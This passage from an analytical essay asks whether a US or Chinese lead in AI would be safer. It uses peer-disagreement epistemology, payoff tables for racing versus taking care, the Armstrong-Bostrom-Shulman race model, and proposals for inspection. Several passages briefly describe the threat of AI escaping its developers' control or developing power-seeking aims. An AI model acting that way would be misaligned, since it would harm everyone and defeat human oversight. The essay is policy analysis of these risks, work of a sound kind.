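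One objection is that Ann is taking her views on these other subjects for granted. Elga replies that if she sets aside everything she and Beth dispute, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's judgement, so his theory doesn't clearly settle the case. An American who thinks elections are the best protection against tyranny and a Party theorist who thinks they put the rich in charge may be in the same position. Each can keep his view without breaking Elga's rule. But the rule permits both views equally, and it gives a minister in Nairobi no reason to agree with either.

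Many disputes about AI are also shallower than this. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and his American counterparts agree that humans must control nuclear weapons and that crises can escalate by mistake. Elga says that people who share that much usually have to give each other's opinions significant weight.

A better reason for treating the two sides unequally is censorship. A Chinese scholar who can't publish evidence against his government, and may struggle to read it, is in a worse position to judge that government than an American scholar is to judge hers. This reason meets Christensen's condition, because we can establish that China censors its scholars without first deciding who should lead in AI. An American can therefore give Chinese praise of Chinese power much less weight than American criticism of American power.

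That preserves much of her case, but she still can't ignore Chinese opinion. Christensen considers two pollsters who reach conflicting results, one with a slightly smaller sample. The pollster with the larger sample has some reason to favour her own result, but she should still revise it substantially. Americans also don't have better evidence on every question. A Chinese engineer may know more about how Chinese laboratories work, and an Iranian may know things about American power that a voter in Ohio has never had to think about. Above all, showing that a Chinese witness is unreliable doesn't show that an American one is reliable, so it removes an objection to the American's view without giving a reason for it.

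People in third countries may be the closest thing to neutral judges, because they have less national pride at stake. In Pew's survey, they trusted the United States on AI somewhat more than China, but many of them know little about either country's AI labs.

### Insincere claims and false ones

A defender of a democratic lead might also say that Chinese officials don't believe their own claims. If my friend deliberately set her watch to the wrong time, it is no evidence that mine is slow. Similarly, a diplomat who praises Chinese dominance in public but secretly fears it doesn't really disagree with Americans who fear it. To the extent that Chinese claims are insincere, Americans needn't treat them as a challenge to their own judgement.

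Some of the claims are surely insincere, but it is hard to say which. Chinese officials also complain about American dominance to each other, so that complaint is probably sincere in part. The same suspicion applies to American companies that invoke China when they want contracts or lighter regulation. Rejecting every statement made by someone who profits from it would also rule out much of the testimony for the democratic-lead argument. The fifth step of the argument from symmetry requires only that trusting one's own side would lead people in different countries to opposite answers, whether or not their opponents are sincere.

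A simpler objection is that a false claim by one side can't refute a true claim by the other. Two defendants may both plead not guilty when only one of them did it. A jury that acquitted or convicted both because their pleas matched would be wrong about one of them. Bronfenbrenner's schoolchildren were silly to suspect that prisoners had planted the trees along Soviet roads, but the Soviet Union had used forced labour on an enormous scale.

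This objection is correct. Matching claims do not show that the two countries are equally dangerous, and if an American lead would in fact be safer, it would remain safer however many Chinese officials claimed the opposite. But a country that would use its lead dangerously could also claim good intentions, so the claim alone does not show that an American lead is safer. By making this objection, the defender of a democratic lead accepts that the case has to rest on something other than claims of good intentions.

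### Resting the case on institutions

A defender of a democratic lead could drop every statement about American character and argue only that courts, elections, a free press and companies that can refuse military work make it harder for an American government to misuse AI. Aschenbrenner's point that democracies can correct their mistakes is partly an argument of this kind.

One way to check whether such an argument works equally well for either side is to swap the countries' names. People in Washington and Beijing reach different answers if the standard is to trust the country whose intentions they know to be good. They should reach the same answer if the standard is whether a country's government can lose in court, provided they can both read the rulings. That standard would favour China if China had independent courts and the United States didn't.

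Swapping the countries' names also shows that some arguments only appear to be about institutions. Ding and Jiang's contrast between American and Chinese nuclear command works just as well with the names swapped. So does the argument of Americans who count Chinese military contracts with technology companies as a threat but American ones as an ordinary part of defence.

A Chinese critic can still dispute the choice of standard. Li Yan prefers to judge a government by whether it can control its technology companies, and China would do well on that standard. Someone who already knows which country will win on each standard can easily pick the convenient one. It is safer to begin with dangers that people in both countries recognize, such as AI that escapes its developers' control, and then ask what evidence would show that a country had reduced them. Almost anyone would accept published test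 results as evidence, as well as the presence of inspectors whom the government couldn't dismiss.

Defenders who accept this standard give up quite a lot. Their argument now depends on facts that can change, so it weakens if an American president ignores the courts and strengthens if Congress requires outside inspection by law. It no longer favours the United States as such, because another country, or a group of countries, might have stronger checks. It also applies much better to Americans than to foreigners. They still need a separate argument that an American lead is safer than a rough balance.

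### The versions that fall and the versions that survive

The table applies this test to the main American claims and to some Chinese ones. A claim "falls" if its support depends entirely on trusting the speaker's own side. A claim that falls might still be true.

| Claim | Main support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "good guys" should have the strongest AI | confidence in American intentions | falls |
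| American developers are careful and Chinese ones are reckless | partly reputation, partly published tests | survives only as far as the tests support it |
| America would use its lead to slow down | hope that leaders will show restraint | falls until something binds them |
| A dictatorship with powerful AI could make its rule permanent | how dictators keep and lose power | survives |
| American courts, elections and newspapers limit the misuse of AI | public record | survives, more for Americans than for foreigners |
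| China is a responsible major country that never seeks hegemony | confidence in Chinese intentions | falls |
| A stronger Chinese military always helps peace | confidence in Chinese intentions | falls |
| Chinese open-weight models make an American monopoly harder | models that anyone can download | survives for models already released |

Losing the claim in the third row does the most damage to the argument for a democratic lead. Without that claim, people who worry mainly about accidents have little reason to want an American lead, and so far the evidence for it consists mainly of promises. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to pause when a model fails certain tests and letting outsiders verify the pause. The claim would then rest on a rule whose enforcement a sceptic in Beijing could check.

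The claims about dictatorship and American institutions hold up better, but the obedient robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands pose a problem for them. An American president with the same soldiers would have less to fear from a court order, because the soldiers could not refuse an illegal command. Today's court rulings and elections are evidence about a government that still needs people to obey it. Anyone who wants to rely on courts and elections after an American victory in AI has to explain which of them would still work, and who could tell if they stopped working.

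## What happens when both governments act on the belief

Even if courts, elections and a free press would make an American lead much safer than a Chinese one, as defenders of a democratic lead argue, trying to get ahead could still make the world less safe. Chinese leaders will respond to what America does, and they may fear an American lead as much as American leaders fear a Chinese one. A hypothetical game illustrates the problem.

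### A game in which both sides lose

Suppose two countries are developing very powerful AI. Each can either take care or hurry by skipping tests and precautions. If both take care, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that ruins everything for both. The chance rises to 12% if one hurries and 20% if both do. A country that hurries alone finishes first 90% of the time. If both hurry or both take care, each is equally likely to finish first.

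Each country values its own lead at 100, the other's lead at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both take care, each can expect:

0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57

The same calculation gives the other results:

| | The rival takes care | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This country takes care | 57 | 25 |
| This country hurries | 81 | 48 |

A government does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 81 instead of 57 if the rival takes care, and 48 instead of 25 if the rival hurries. The rival faces the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry and get 48 although both would have got 57 if they had taken care.

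Suppose the American belief is true and the Chinese one false, so that an American lead is worth 100 to the world and a Chinese lead only 20. This doesn't change what either government does, because each acts on what it believes. The chance that America leads and there is no catastrophe is 47.5% if both take care and 40% if both hurry. Hurrying on both sides therefore makes the outcome Americans want less likely, even though they are right to want it.

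The problem arises because each side places so little value on the other's lead. If each valued it at 90, taking care would be the better choice whatever the other did. A country whose rival took care would get 90 by taking care and 87 by hurrying. If the rival hurried, the figures would be 80 and 76.

If only America holds the fearful belief, America hurries while China takes care. The risk is 12% and America's expected payoff is 81, so a strategist in Washington who thinks only about American fears will find hurrying very attractive. But if China holds the mirrored belief, both countries hurry, the risk rises to 20%, and America's expected payoff falls to 48. Hurrying is still America's best reply, but it now leaves America worse off than if both had taken care.

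China would have reason to hurry even if its leaders didn't think a Chinese lead would be good. Suppose they would prefer that nobody led, and value a Chinese lead at 60 and an American one at 20. They would still do better by hurrying than by taking care, whether America took care (49 against 38) or hurried (32 against 21). Chinese officials often make the danger claim and seldom make the leadership claim, but belief in the danger claim is enough to produce the bad result.

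### Changes that overturn the result

The game assumes that the two countries are equally able, choose once without seeing each other's choice, agree about the risks, and can't make a binding agreement. The numbers are invented, but some changes to them affect the result much more than others.

| Change to the game | What the countries then do |
|---|---|
| Each values the rival's lead at more than about 82 | both take care |
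| A country that hurries alone wins less than about 56% of the time | both take care |
| The risk is 40% if one hurries and 45% if both do | each takes care only if it expects the other to |
| America wins 95% of the time, whatever either country does | both take care |

People choose different numbers partly because they expect different things of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. The "dominance" camp thinks the first country to build superintelligence will be able to control it and overpower everyone else. People in this camp will put a low value on a rival's lead and a low figure on the risk, so they have the strongest reasons to hurry. The "replacement" camp thinks AI will take over much human work without letting one country overpower the rest. On this view, a rival's lead means losing some markets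 and influence, and valuing it at 90 may be about right. The "extinction" camp expects people to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so the winner's nationality hardly matters. Two governments with the same opinion of each other could therefore still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about the technology.

The advantage of hurrying may also be smaller than people assume. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that good regulation often helps companies, because clear rules attract investment and uncertain liability stalls developers. If so, a country would gain little by skipping precautions and would have less reason to hurry. But much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and it may not apply to AI. A car maker that has to cut pollution may invent a better engine, whereas an AI laboratory that waits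 six months for a safety test may only finish six months later.

### Why rivals who want the same thing may not get it

The third row of the table describes what political scientists call a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the name from Rousseau's story of men who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each man prefers the stag but will chase a rabbit if he thinks someone else is about to. Reassurance can solve this problem, but it isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would also like to take advantage of the other's cooperation.

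Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else does. In the game, this is the fear of taking care while the rival hurries, and getting 25. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got slightly ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, falling behind in AI would be less frightening.

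Officials may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might, the option that corresponds to the 57 in the table of payoffs. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" also omits that option.

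Jervis's other example is from 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended the NATO treaty in the Senate. He said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Someone who thinks like this will take every objection as evidence of guilt. If Americans assume that Beijing knows their lead is defensive, they will take Chinese efforts to catch up as proof of aggression. Chinese officials who believe that a stronger Chinese military always helps peace can make the same mistake about American export controls.

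### Enmity in a model of an AI race

In the invented game, a country has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets competing teams choose any level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

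A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, and there are *n* teams, each will choose:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Teams take fewer precautions when they dislike each other more, when there are more of them, and when skill matters less than taking risks.

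The invented game has an enmity of 0.8, since each country values the other's lead at 20 out of 100. In the version where each values it at 90, enmity is 0.1. For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 63% | 39% |
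| Everyone's capability | 59% | 10% |

The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But in the model, as in the invented game, less enmity always means less risk. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front.

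The model also partly supports the argument for a democratic lead. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 takes only a quarter of the possible precautions, while one who is ahead by 0.8 takes all of them. But teams in this model get their leads by chance. If a government gets its lead by hurrying, it takes the risks before it gets the safety benefit.

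### Losing, war and loss of control

The invented game uses a single number for catastrophe, but Rendall and colleagues describe three separate dangers of a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI.

The simplest danger of a race is losing it. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, so an American government that starts a race to prevent a Chinese lead may bring one about.

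A race could cause war in several ways. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions, which may tempt a weaker country to automate its nuclear forces, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might also attack a rival's data centres if it saw that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power for running computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

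If Chinese leaders came to believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that the first country to reach superintelligence can disarm everyone else, they would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack American laboratories before the United States reached it. This is a problem for his argument. Their disbelief may make such an attack less likely, but it may also make them careless about the technology.

Rendall and colleagues think losing control of AI could be far worse than the familiar dangers of earlier arms races. Hurried developers have less time to make AI do what they intend, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the danger to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who really believed the slogan would value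 a rival's lead below 0, and in the game would accept an even higher risk of catastrophe to prevent it.

The third danger deserves more weight the more likely AI is to develop harmful aims, and experts disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

### Is China racing?

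These arguments assume that both countries will compete. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke say in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that American companies are racing each other and using China as a justification. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

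There is good evidence that China's government was not pursuing superintelligence in the way Aschenbrenner feared. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of its influential advisers doubted AGI was close, and they saw no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the AI Plus programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would probably require. Transformer's writer has worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the subject, so the article isn't entirely independent confirmation, but readers can check the wording of the plans.

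Some Americans also gained from telling the story. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The more recent evidence is less reassuring. Mint reports that Z.ai claimed in August 2026 to have matched Anthropic's Mythos, as Beijing had wanted. In July, its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would focus for two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, though Transformer estimated earlier in the year that the company had raised only about $2 billion.

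Even so, Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that China is racing. They point out that the US government isn't racing consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right that the idea of a race to superintelligence is mainly American. But China also treats AI as a contest, and its officials have told each other for years to seize the initiative and the commanding heights. In the game, a country counts as hurrying if it skips precautions because it is afraid of falling behind, whether or not it wants superintelligence.

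If China is still fairly calm, America's best choice in the game depends on how China would respond to an American dash for the lead. By hurrying, America gets 81 if China stays careful, but only 48 if China hurries too. If the chance that China would hurry in response is more than about 73%, America does better by taking care, provided China would also take care. Beijing's response to Mythos suggests that the chance is considerable.

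American talk of winning can also weaken the people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in 2025. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling in this way.

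### The case for trying to lead anyway

Defenders of an American lead often reply that China will compete whatever the United States does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that they say this more often than they argue that an American effort would be worthwhile even if it provoked a Chinese one. If China is certain to hurry, hurrying is also America's better choice in the game, since it gets 48 that way and only 25 by taking care. But a Chinese planner can say the same about America, and can cite Trump's rejection of a slowdown as evidence. The reply also doesn't weaken the case for slowing down together, which gives each side 57.

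Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead gives the leader time is stronger. Suppose America's lead in the game were so large that it would win 95% of the time whatever anyone did. If China took care, America would get 91 by taking care and 84 by hurrying, so it would have no reason to cut corners. China would have no reason to hurry either, but it could expect only 23, which would give it a motive to steal the technology or attack the laboratories. The game doesn't allow this, but real governments can do it.

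Rendall and colleagues doubt other parts of the plan. They say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let America reach superintelligence, and that America could then force China to accept safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government, without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in America. And the plan needs a US government that wants to use its lead to make AI safer, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

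A lead may also disappear before anyone can use it. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures published in 2025. On those figures, a country that gave up safety rules to get ahead would have accepted lasting harm for a few months' advantage. But benchmark scores measure a lead imperfectly, and America's advantage in computing power has been much larger.

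A government can also try to lead without hurrying. Amodei, for example, proposes slowing American companies while restricting China's access to chips. This could preserve a lead without American companies taking more risks. But it gives China another reason to fear American power, and Chinese companies may skip precautions to make up for the chips they can't buy. The policy therefore works best if chip shortages slow China more than fear speeds it up, and nobody has shown that they do.

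Jervis himself gives the most serious warning about restraint. Britain's leaders in the 1930s understood that hostile behaviour can come from fear, and hoped that meeting Hitler's legitimate grievances would satisfy him. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but Germany was aggressive and the policy helped it. An American government that slows down because it believes China is only frightened could make a similar mistake, as could a Chinese government that trusts America.

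### Limits that don't depend on trust

Inspection can help even when neither government thinks well of the other or knows whether it is frightened or aggressive. Suppose the two countries agree to take care, but one secretly hurries. If inspectors catch it, the other hurries too. The cheat scores 81 if it escapes detection and 48 if it doesn't. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors catch about 73% of cheats. If limits on data centres also reduced a cheat's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, catching a little over half would be enough.

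The inspectors would have to be careful about what they revealed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that know nothing. A report that a rival was about to finish could start a panic, while a report that it was following the agreed precautions would calm the other side. But it may be hard to check the precautions without learning about the capabilities.

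*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification research may be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of checking nuclear agreements, which helped make arms control possible. The Open Skies Treaty later allowed countries to fly unarmed planes over each other's territory and let the host country inspect the planes first. AI will probably be harder to check than missile silos, which a camera can find, because the same computers can train a dangerous model or serve an online shop. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available machines, which would make limits on large data centres less useful.

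A country can help its rival prevent accidents without an agreement. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. America gained because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think countries should share ways of controlling AI for the same reason. If shared methods halved every risk in the invented game, both countries would still hurry, but each would get 54 rather than 48. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. A leader that shares such methods may therefore give away part of its lead.

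Neither government seems to have publicly offered to let the other inspect its laboratories. China's 2021 proposal on military AI did not provide for inspections, and its foreign ministry, according to Mint, described American calls for a slowdown as part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Trump has also rejected a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as Transformer reports. Common rules would be hard to negotiate while both governments hold these positions.

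The two governments agree that humans must control nuclear weapons, and they are talking about AI. Jervis suggests breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. They could begin by exchanging reports of accidents, then run the same safety tests, and only later let inspectors into data centres. If the game is repeated, a country that cheats gains 24 once but loses 9 in every later round in which both hurry, so after three such rounds it is worse off. But if the first country to build superintelligence can end the contest, there will be no later rounds in which to retaliate, just when cheating is most tempting. The two governments would therefore need working inspections before either came close to building it.
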